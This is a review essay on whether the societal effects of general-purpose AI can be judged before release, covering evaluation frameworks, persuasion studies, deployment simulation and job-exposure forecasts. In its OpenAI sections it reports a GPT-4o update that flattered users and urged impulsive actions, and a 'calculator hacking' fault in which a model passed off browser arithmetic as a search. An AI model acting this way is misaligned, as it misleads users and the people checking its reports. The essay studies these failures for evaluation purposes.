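# Can the Societal Impacts of General-Purpose AI Be Assessed Before Deployment?

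## Why societal impacts are hard to know before deployment

A general-purpose AI model or system can do many kinds of tasks and has no single intended use. The best-known examples are large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and produce new text in response to requests. People use the same model to write computer code, draft letters, cheat on homework and talk about their troubles. Governments, companies and researchers want to know how these systems will affect work, politics, wellbeing and public institutions, but they disagree about how much anyone can find out before people start using them.

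A model is the trained program itself, while a system is the product a developer builds around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface and web access. Deployment means making a system available to users, whether to a small group, to the public or as downloadable weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which anyone can then run and alter). "Before deployment" is an inexact phrase because a developer can open a system to a few hundred testers, watch what happens and widen access in steps, a practice OpenAI has defended under the name "iterative deployment".

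A societal impact is a change that a system causes in people's lives, institutions, the economy or the environment, as distinct from what the system outputs. For example, a companion app is a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, and its output is text, such as a warm reply that agrees with whatever the user has just written. A capability evaluation, which tests what a system outputs or can do without studying its users, can record how often such replies contain errors or encourage a harmful plan. Finding out whether the user is lonelier after a month takes a human interaction evaluation, which studies what happens to people who use a system or see its output. A systemic impact evaluation, which looks at society, the economy or the environment as a whole, is needed to find out whether a country with millions of such users ends up with fewer friendships or busier therapists. Researchers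 at Google DeepMind have built an assessment framework on these three levels.

Results at one level do not carry over to the next. Bengio and colleagues report that tens of millions of people use companion apps, and that a small minority of them grow lonelier and spend less time with other people. That alone does not show that the apps caused this, because lonely people may be more likely to download them. To attribute the loneliness to the apps, researchers must estimate what would have happened to the same people without them.

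### The Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty is much older than language models. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it easily but know too little about its consequences to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

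*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers and legislators could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or polluted cities. Today everyone can see the damage, but change is slow because so many other technologies depend on the car.

Some of this dependence already exists for general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues note that applications in healthcare, finance and education rely on a small number of models, and that fixing a fault after deployment disrupts the operations that depend on the model. They also report that leading systems have at least 700 million weekly users and were adopted faster than the personal computer. The period in which changes are easy to make may therefore be short.

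Collingridge expected little from better prediction. He thought it hopeless to plan for a new technology by assigning probabilities to the possible outcomes and picking the option with the best expected result, as Bayesian decision theorists recommend, because nobody can yet list the outcomes. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, if the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and if they can undo the damage at small expense. Genus and Stirling list several related strategies, such as keeping a range of technical options open and choosing designs whose performance tolerates error.

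Whether a company can reverse a deployment depends heavily on its form. A company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

Croy objects, however, that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on keeping a technology correctable. In 1908 nobody could have estimated how bad pollution from cars would be or what it would cost to monitor the air for it. Expensive safeguards are a waste if mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, so choosing a correctable path still requires some prediction. Croy responds that people are never completely ignorant of a technology's consequences or completely unable to change it. The electric car was new in 1990, but its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the first cars because the world had decades of experience with driving. The same applies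 to a new language model, because hundreds of millions of people already use its predecessors.

Meanwhile, under the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, the US Congress had set up the Office of Technology Assessment, a small expert agency, to give legislators early indications of the likely good and bad effects of new technologies. The agency produced about 750 reports before Congress ended its funding in 1995. They generally laid out policy options and the probable consequences of each, and left the choice to the legislators. One of them, *Automation of America's Offices* (1985), examined the likely effects, up to 2000, of equipment that offices were already buying. It fell in Croy's middle ground because the technology had a recognisable setting and some track record.

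*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, lists the types of issue on which risk management has tended to be most difficult and contentious. At least two of them apply to general-purpose AI. Its risks depend strongly on how people and political institutions respond to it, and its capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined.

### The argument from context

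One family of arguments starts from the fact that a general-purpose model, unlike office automation, has no particular setting. These arguments hold that a technology's impact depends on who uses it, for what purpose and within which institutions. A general-purpose model fixes none of these, since the same weights can serve a school, a call centre and a fraudster. Tests of the model alone therefore cannot establish what its impact will be, because they leave out part of what determines it.

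*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes its case with the example of phishing, in which attackers send emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models can write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the email itself may contain nothing malicious. It might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The harm lies in the web page or attachment, which the attacker never has to show the model. A developer who wanted a model that never writes phishing emails would have to make it refuse to write emails at all, including marketing emails. Disinformation works similarly, since an adversary can have a model summarise true news stories accurately and add the misleading context afterwards.

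Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, whether malicious or not (a student's homework question looks like anyone else's). They think the argument holds less strongly for bias, accidents and several other failures, and they accept that studying models makes sense when the concern is people relying too much on flawed legal or medical advice. They also allow exceptions within misuse. Child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, and a model that reproduces copyrighted text from memory creates a problem in any setting.

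Narayanan and Kapoor's essay first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but they withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person depicted has consented. Many developers nonetheless have their models refuse all nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile tradeoff. Refusing to make any nude images burdens legitimate users far less than refusing to write any emails would. So even when harm depends on context, a developer can sometimes make a sensible decision about the model without knowing that context.

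Getting from misuse to societal impact takes a further step. In the phishing example, the model's input lacks the relevant context when the request is made. Someone assessing the model before release can find out how much phishing already occurs, how well email filters work, and how many more recipients click when a language model has written the message. But the assessor doesn't know how millions of people and organisations will adopt the system, and can't learn this from any amount of access to the model.

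Scholars around FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, had worked on this second problem earlier. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst and colleagues criticised computer scientists' habit of abstraction, which treats a program as a self-contained component with inputs and outputs. For example, the effect of a criminal court's risk score on a defendant depends on what judges do with it, which a test of the score's accuracy does not measure. They warned that a tool designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another, and that introducing a tool can change the behaviour of the people around it. They were writing about systems with a narrow purpose, but the first warning applies even more strongly to general-purpose models, which developers build for use in many settings.

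Raji and colleagues made a related criticism of benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare models. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), they argued that a finite collection of tasks cannot represent general ability, however broad its title. If that is right, a high score is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a particular workplace or clinic, and even weaker evidence of its consequences there. The research institute Data & Society makes the strongest claim on its page *AI on the Ground*, that only observing, listening to and speaking with the people affected can give a full understanding of AI's impact. Because this claim concerns full understanding, one can accept it and still expect to learn something useful before deployment.

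Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep tests before release but change their purpose. In red teaming, testers attack a system or try to make it behave badly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this can show what attackers will soon be able to do, which gives defenders time to prepare. For example, it may show that attackers will be able to automate a whole attack, from searching a victim's social media profiles to taking over the victim's account. They think red teaming is uninformative about whether people can misuse a model, because people always can. They want outside parties to lead red teaming, since a developer gains little by discovering a dangerous use that it cannot prevent.

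They also recommend measuring marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to that from existing models and other technologies. An assessor can attempt this counterfactual comparison early. A framework to which both contributed rated the marginal risk of openly released models as low for automated vulnerability detection and substantial for intimate images made without consent. Such ratings go out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

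### Replies to the argument

O'Keefe (2024) replied to the essay within weeks in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreeing with several of its points but rejecting the blanket form of its thesis. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting of use, and that finding the best place for each takes skill and care. This argument is about where to intervene, so it does not refute the second premise. It does show that "safety depends on context" is a poor reason to neglect the model, and the exceptions Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make support the same conclusion.

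Although a model does not determine who uses it, a deployer can partly control who does. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma (2025)* notes that, as in the phishing example, the same request may be harmless or harmful, and proposes supplying the missing context by verifying users, for instance through their institutional affiliation. A system open only to verified biologists has a narrower range of possible impacts than one open to everybody, so an assessor can say more about them before deployment. Access controls do not work for downloadable weights, which people can run outside any controlled service.

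Scenarios can supply context too. Assessors can ask what would happen if a school let pupils draft essays with a chatbot, and run a trial in a few classrooms, without knowing how every school will use it. The answer is a conditional prediction about the effect of a particular use by particular people. Bengio and colleagues include scenario planning among their methods for identifying risks. But assessors may miss uses that later turn out to matter, and Bengio and colleagues judge that the diversity of uses makes it very difficult to design tests for every failure.

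Still, developers could find some failures that seem to support the argument from context before deployment if they tested for them. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only during deployment, but the researchers found these errors by experiment. A developer could run the same experiment before release, although it would not measure how many users act on the bad advice.

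Finally, some impacts occur before deployment, so nobody has to predict them. Training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the developer can measure the electricity consumed before releasing the model. The developer can also assess the working conditions of the people who label training data. A framework by Irene Solaiman and colleagues assigns such impacts to the base system, meaning the model and its components considered without any particular application. The argument from context does not apply to these impacts, but it does apply to the energy a system consumes in use, which depends on how many people use it and for what.

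Tests of a model can reveal harms that would occur in nearly every setting, and studies of specified settings can reveal more, but neither shows how large an effect will be once people and institutions have adapted to the system. Narayanan and Kapoor approached this question in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that compares AI with electricity and the internet. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguished between the invention of methods, the development of products, and the spread of those products through early adoption and adaptation. He stressed that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful.

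By November 2026 the position had become a research programme. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a non-profit to study the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and its effects. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society. In their example from medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so a forecast of cures must include the institutions that run and regulate trials. They plan to measure specific benefits and harms, and to keep testing frontier models on long, open-ended tasks for early warning of what is coming.

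### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers have to make decisions about general-purpose AI before its societal effects are well understood, because capabilities change quickly while evidence about those effects takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". If a government acts early, it may impose measures that prove unnecessary, ineffective or even harmful, and these may become entrenched. But waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

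This dilemma resembles Collingridge's, but he worried that a technology would become too expensive to change while governments waited, whereas Bengio and colleagues stress the damage that may occur before the evidence arrives. They also trace part of the ignorance to causes other than the difficulty of forecasting, such as developers keeping much of what they know about their training data and internal tests to themselves. Policymakers could reduce that part of the dilemma by requiring disclosure, without any advance in forecasting. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and the dilemma by itself does not favor either acting early or waiting. How much evidence a government needs before acting depends on how bad the possible harm is and how easily the measure can be reversed.

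The camps partly overlap. Kapoor and Bommasani belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. According to the DeepMind and Solaiman frameworks, developers can do a good deal of structured assessment before deployment. O'Keefe defends intervening on the model where that is the best place to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor would use early tests chiefly as warnings and put most defences against misuse outside the model. Data & Society holds that full understanding requires fieldwork among the people affected. Bengio and colleagues consider pre-deployment tests necessary but an unreliable guide to real-world risk. They disagree about how much a developer or regulator can justifiably infer from a good result before release about what will happen afterwards.

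## What tests before deployment measure and miss

The confidence that a good pre-release result can justify depends on what the test measured. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) presents a Google DeepMind framework that sorts tests by what they examine, an idea borrowed from safety engineering. Engineers in industries with hazardous materials traditionally checked each component separately and judged the whole system by the combined results. That approach fails when people and software interact freely, because the interaction itself can cause harm.

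A capability evaluation for misinformation can put factual questions to a chatbot and count the wrong answers. Whether people believe those answers depends on who is asking, why, and whether the application clearly labels AI-generated content. Testing that takes a human interaction evaluation, which studies people using the chatbot. Any harm to public knowledge or trust in the media also depends on things outside the conversation, such as people's norms about sharing information and whether there are fact-checkers. A chatbot that makes fewer errors than its predecessor could still mislead more people if its users stop checking its answers.

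Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. For the third, systemic impact, Weidinger and colleagues concede that an AI system's direct impacts may not be known until after deployment. They think forecasts and experience with comparable technologies can give initial insights before then. They are more optimistic about the human interaction layer, where psychologists can run controlled experiments. However, some effects, such as growing isolation, may appear only after frequent use.

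Irene Solaiman and colleagues, whose framework is a chapter in an Oxford Handbook, divide the field by whether an evaluator needs a social setting at all. They list seven categories that evaluators can examine in a base system:

- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- cultural values and sensitive content
- disparate performance across groups
- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
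- environmental costs
- the labour of preparing data and moderating content

Five more categories of impact have to be assessed in a societal context: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Labour and the environment appear in both lists. A developer can report what it pays its data labellers, for example, but cannot tell from the model how many illustrators will lose work. By this division, tests of the base system do not cover most of the effects that worry politicians.

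### What developers and outsiders report

Evaluations in practice have only partly followed the frameworks. Weidinger and colleagues collected every evaluation they knew of that had been applied to a generative AI system up to October 2023. Of these, 85.6% concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*). These shares do not measure effort, since one long study of users can take more effort than many automated benchmarks. Coverage was thin even within the first layer, capability. Of 83 evaluations of representational harms, 60 covered only text, and the group found no evaluations of video at all.

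Weidinger and Isaac would make model developers mainly responsible for evaluating capabilities, application developers for evaluating human interaction, and outside bodies for evaluating systemic impact. A model developer's release report would therefore consist mostly of capability results even if everyone did their share.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used the seven base-system categories to score 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources that appeared later. A score of 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to interpret the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

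Reuel and colleagues' sampling method favours third parties. They found outside work largely by searching for evaluations in each category, so a paper that evaluated nothing was unlikely to be included. They included a developer's report because a model had been released, and scored it zero for every category it left out. The 248 later sources also include 17 that came entirely from developers and 20 in which developers tested their own models alongside others. The scores measure how fully a source describes an evaluation, so a poor test with a thorough write-up can still earn a 3.

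These seven categories depend least on how people will use the model, so dependence on context cannot explain most of the developers' low scores. Reuel and colleagues admit that bias also depends on context, but think a model's associations are still a useful indication of it. Scores for environmental reporting averaged 2.25 for the four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022, and 0.18 for the eleven from the same quarter of 2025. Developers evidently knew how to report these impacts and mostly stopped. An interviewee at a for-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Only 8% of developers' reports covered the labour of data workers and moderators, and outsiders can do little to fill that gap without access to the company's records.

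### Experiments on people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, helped run a human interaction evaluation on political persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a political stance. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so that the researchers could estimate what participants would have thought without one.

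The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by an average of 11.8 points. In a follow-up one month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. All the underlying models were already public, although the researchers trained some of them further to make them more persuasive. A developer could run the same experiment on an unreleased model.

The result of a persuasion test might not stay valid for long. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were of equal scale and differed only in the later stages of training. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using a hundred times as much computing power for initial training would add 3.2 points. They also trained a separate model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that a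 small open model using this method matched or exceeded the persuasiveness of much larger frontier models. Even if a developer tests a model before publishing its weights, somebody else can make it considerably more persuasive afterwards.

AISI is uncertain about the effect outside the laboratory. Persuasion was strongest in long conversations dense with factual claims, and nobody knows how many people would seek these out. Participants averaged seven turns even though they could have stopped after two and still been paid, which suggests some interest. But they had signed up for a survey, and the experiment cannot show how such conversations would affect an election. AISI has also studied how people use chatbots to find political information and whether they want AI to be more human-like.

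The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried several kinds of test on the same applications. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme has three levels of testing, set out in the *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024). Model testing confirms claimed capabilities, red teaming stress-tests the application, and field testing examines how people use it in ordinary circumstances. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST tested these as complete applications, whether or not the underlying models were already public.

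The tasks were deliberately harmless. Testers asked for information about a television series without spoilers, planned a meal or planned a trip. Spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, and invented travel details for any falsehood that a model states with confidence. Annotators labelled 508 dialogues, and human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk, and gave three examples:

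| Level of testing | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful. In the model tests, the travel planner and the TV guide looked safer than they did in ordinary use, while the meal planner looked more than twice as risky. The meal planner may have looked riskier because its eight fixed prompts were unusually awkward, with a nut allergy, a coeliac guest and a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". The field scores also include users' own impressions, which the model tests lack, but the pattern is the same with the annotators' labels alone. Three applications and a handful of prompts are far too few to establish how often model tests are misleading. They do show that model tests can understate or overstate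 risk, so a developer cannot correct the results by assuming that real use is always worse.

ARIA's field test did not measure impact either. Its questionnaire recorded testers' intentions by asking how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. NIST has described larger field tests, in which perhaps several thousand participants would use applications over multiple sessions under test or control conditions. It has also raised the possibility of later examining workforce effects, and in September 2026 it published a manual for planning evaluations of this type.

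*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the human participants with simulated users and used a language model to score ten models on 809 metrics. Despite its name, it therefore tests how models behave.

### Impact assessments without a named use

Well before chatbots became popular, governments had a procedure for assessing AI systems before use. In this procedure, called an algorithmic impact assessment, an organisation describes the system it plans to use, the decision the system will make or support, and the people affected. Canada's federal government, for example, requires its departments to complete one before they automate administrative decisions.

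In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain why tests before deployment work for systems with one task. For a program that predicts which tenants will pay their rent, the task determines what to measure, the inputs are limited to rental applications, and different evaluators can use records of past tenants to check the same predictions and compare error rates between groups. A language model learns by predicting missing words, so evaluators have no comparable decision to examine and no particular group to protect. They resort to the kind of general benchmark that Raji and colleagues criticised. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and different prompts can then change how the model behaves, even on what looks like the same task.

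Wang and colleagues therefore want regulators to focus on how models are used and the consequences. They criticise S.B. 1047, a vetoed Californian bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. But they accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, when the risk is severe and plausible, rules on use are impractical, and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms.

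If each deployer carries out its own assessment, much of the old procedure can be used again. A landlord who builds a screening tool on a general-purpose model can identify the decision being made and the applicants it affects. But the landlord knows little about how the developer trained the model, and the developer may change it later. This arrangement also does not cover someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage, because the developer is the only deployer. No single deployer's assessment will reveal effects that arise from many deployments together, such as writing and ideas becoming more alike, which Weidinger and colleagues mention.

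Scenarios can fill some of these gaps. For example, a developer could describe who is likely to ask a model for personal advice and what might go wrong for them, then use records from earlier models to estimate how common such conversations are. This would work reasonably well for familiar uses, although the developer would still decide which scenarios deserve attention.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

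A developer can run many tests and still miss a fault, as OpenAI did with an update to ChatGPT. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users. As well as flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, in which the model answers prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. Some expert testers who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style than with sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. No test in the launch process specifically measured sycophancy,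 although the company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

The test results were good but some testers were uneasy, and OpenAI launched the new version because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see problems in the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

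One interpretation is that only wide use could have revealed the fault. OpenAI had tested in several ways, yet the problem became clear within days of general release. The company says that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, and that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Test questions from 2024 would have underrepresented that use.

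The other reading is that OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy but did not. Sycophancy was a known risk, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged it, and testers can look for it by giving a model bad plans and counting how often it approves them. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding such tests to its launch process and said it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

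The second reading fits this case better, because the fault was in the model's behaviour, which capability evaluations are meant to test. OpenAI's account doesn't measure whether that behaviour led anyone to quit a job or stop taking medicine. The A/B test also complicates the first reading, since it was a small deployment with real users and still gave the wrong signal. Part of the trouble was that OpenAI judged A/B tests by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating it had added to the signals that shaped the model in training. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so an A/B test with ten times as many users could have given the same result.

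### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has since developed a method that depends less on guessing which questions to ask. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the process. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow it, strips out identifying details, and replaces the old model's last reply with one from the new model. Automated graders then count the faults in the new replies to forecast how often the model will make them in use. After release, OpenAI can check the forecast by repeating the count on real traffic.

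*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) tested deployment simulation on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In 13 cases, the frequency of a type of forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. The simulation also gave the model fewer clues that it was being tested. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 99% of the conventional tests.

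For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each fault would stay as common as in the previous model. They were more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 where the rate had changed substantially. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later counted 35.2. It attributes most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which it expects to be able to reduce.

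Replayed conversations would have included the requests for personal advice that users were already making when GPT-4o showed its excessive flattery, but graders would still have needed to treat flattery as a fault. OpenAI judges only a single new reply, so the method cannot follow a user who grows more dependent over weeks. OpenAI also does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Old conversations will not contain new kinds of use that a new model attracts.

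Outside auditors have no access to OpenAI's recent conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own data.

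## Forecasts about jobs, growth and elections, and what followed

OpenAI's simulations forecast how a model will behave. Economists and political scientists have tried to forecast the resulting effects on jobs, growth and elections, and some of their predictions are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### How exposure scores work

Forecasts about jobs usually start from occupational exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Many studies use the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The scores are based on 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations. Human annotators and GPT-4 separately judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality.

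A task is directly exposed if a chatbot alone could save that much time, and exposed with software if the saving would require a tool built on top of the model. Otherwise it is unexposed. Suppose an occupation has 20 equally weighted tasks, of which 5 are directly exposed and 6 are exposed with software. Its exposure is 25% if the 6 tasks count for nothing (5 ÷ 20), 40% if each counts as half (8 ÷ 20) and 55% if they count in full (11 ÷ 20). Eloundou and colleagues mostly use the half weighting, and they give an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplementary ones.

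The estimate depends heavily on how much software tools count. By the human ratings, about 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone. Counting software tools in full raises this to as much as 49%.

None of these figures is a forecast of job losses. If accountants can prepare a tax return in half the time, firms might employ fewer accountants, or lower prices might bring in more clients. Eloundou and colleagues did not try to distinguish these cases or predict when anyone would adopt the tools. They also warned that their annotators did not know many of the occupations well, and that the analysis would be largely invalid if jobs cannot really be broken down into tasks.

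Even the ratings are less reliable than they seem. GPT-4 and the human annotators agreed on direct exposure for about 81% of tasks, but both rated roughly 85% of tasks as not directly exposed, so they would have agreed on about three-quarters of them by chance. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22.

### Testing the scores

*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) tested whether exposure scores depend on the model that assigns them by giving three newer models the same rubric and task descriptions. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the average share of exposed tasks ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, and the share of occupations at high risk from 3% to 51%. With one model's scores, greater exposure was associated with a significant fall in county-level employment, but with another's it was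 associated with a small rise that could have been chance. Researchers therefore can't tell whether work has become more exposed by rescoring the same tasks with a newer model, because the change of model could itself change the scores.

Another test is whether workers in exposed occupations use AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked US workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they used AI for. Different exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores implied, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. In most occupations, fewer than half of workers used AI at all.

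In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined the 2023 scores with records of how people use the company's model, Claude. A task counts towards their measure only if people use Claude for it at work, and it counts for more if they hand the whole task over. According to the 2023 scores, AI could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33% of it. They compared both measures with job growth projections from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Projected growth to 2034 was 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of coverage. The 2023 scores alone showed no such relationship.

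This is weak support because it checks one forecast against another. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) states that the projections are "not intended to be a forecast" but describe what would happen under certain assumptions. These include full employment in the final year and technological progress at its historical pace, so the projections could not show mass unemployment from AI even if it were coming. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that BLS considers research on AI exposure when it decides which occupations to study, so the two sets of numbers are not fully independent.

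The records of use do not represent the workforce well. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4% of US employment. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) reweighted the Anthropic measure to match the workforce, which removed 45% of its association with the BLS projections.

The newest BLS projections also show that exposure alone is a poor predictor of whether employment will rise or fall. Office and administrative work is about as exposed in theory as computer and mathematical work (90% against 94%). BLS expects office and administrative work to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4%, between 2025 and 2035, but expects computer and mathematical work to grow by 7.3%, about twice as fast as employment overall, partly because of demand for AI. The agency has begun publishing its own exposure categories and, TechInformed reports, warns against reading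 them as employment forecasts.

Earlier forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Anthropic's researchers cite a well-known estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to being moved abroad. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily. Official occupational projections have usually got the direction right, but have predicted little more than a straight-line extension of past trends would have.

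### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most prominent evidence that exposure now matters for employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

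Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. This gap does not mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. It opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or were dismissed. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, so there was no sign of widespread displacement.

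Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The comparison assumes that without AI, young people's employment would have grown equally fast in more and less exposed occupations. That assumption is doubtful because interest rates rose steeply from March 2022, technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and exposed jobs are easier to do from home and more likely to require a degree.

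Adjusting for education makes the largest difference. In a slightly different comparison, between the most and the least exposed fifths of occupations, the shortfall for young workers was about 18%. Adjusting for how strongly interest rates affect each occupation left it unchanged. Adjusting for the share of graduates cut it to 9%, and adding interest rates and remote work brought it to 8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring to a job, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

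In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly unemployment insurance claims and found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off after it. A model that dated the effect of AI from November 2022 and ignored interest rates showed a large effect of exposure, but that effect was no longer significant once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates.

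New graduates often cannot claim unemployment insurance, so Frank and colleagues also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT appeared, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were entering jobs highly exposed to AI at a lower rate than earlier classes. They were also entering highly paid jobs at a lower rate, which suggests a broader problem than AI.

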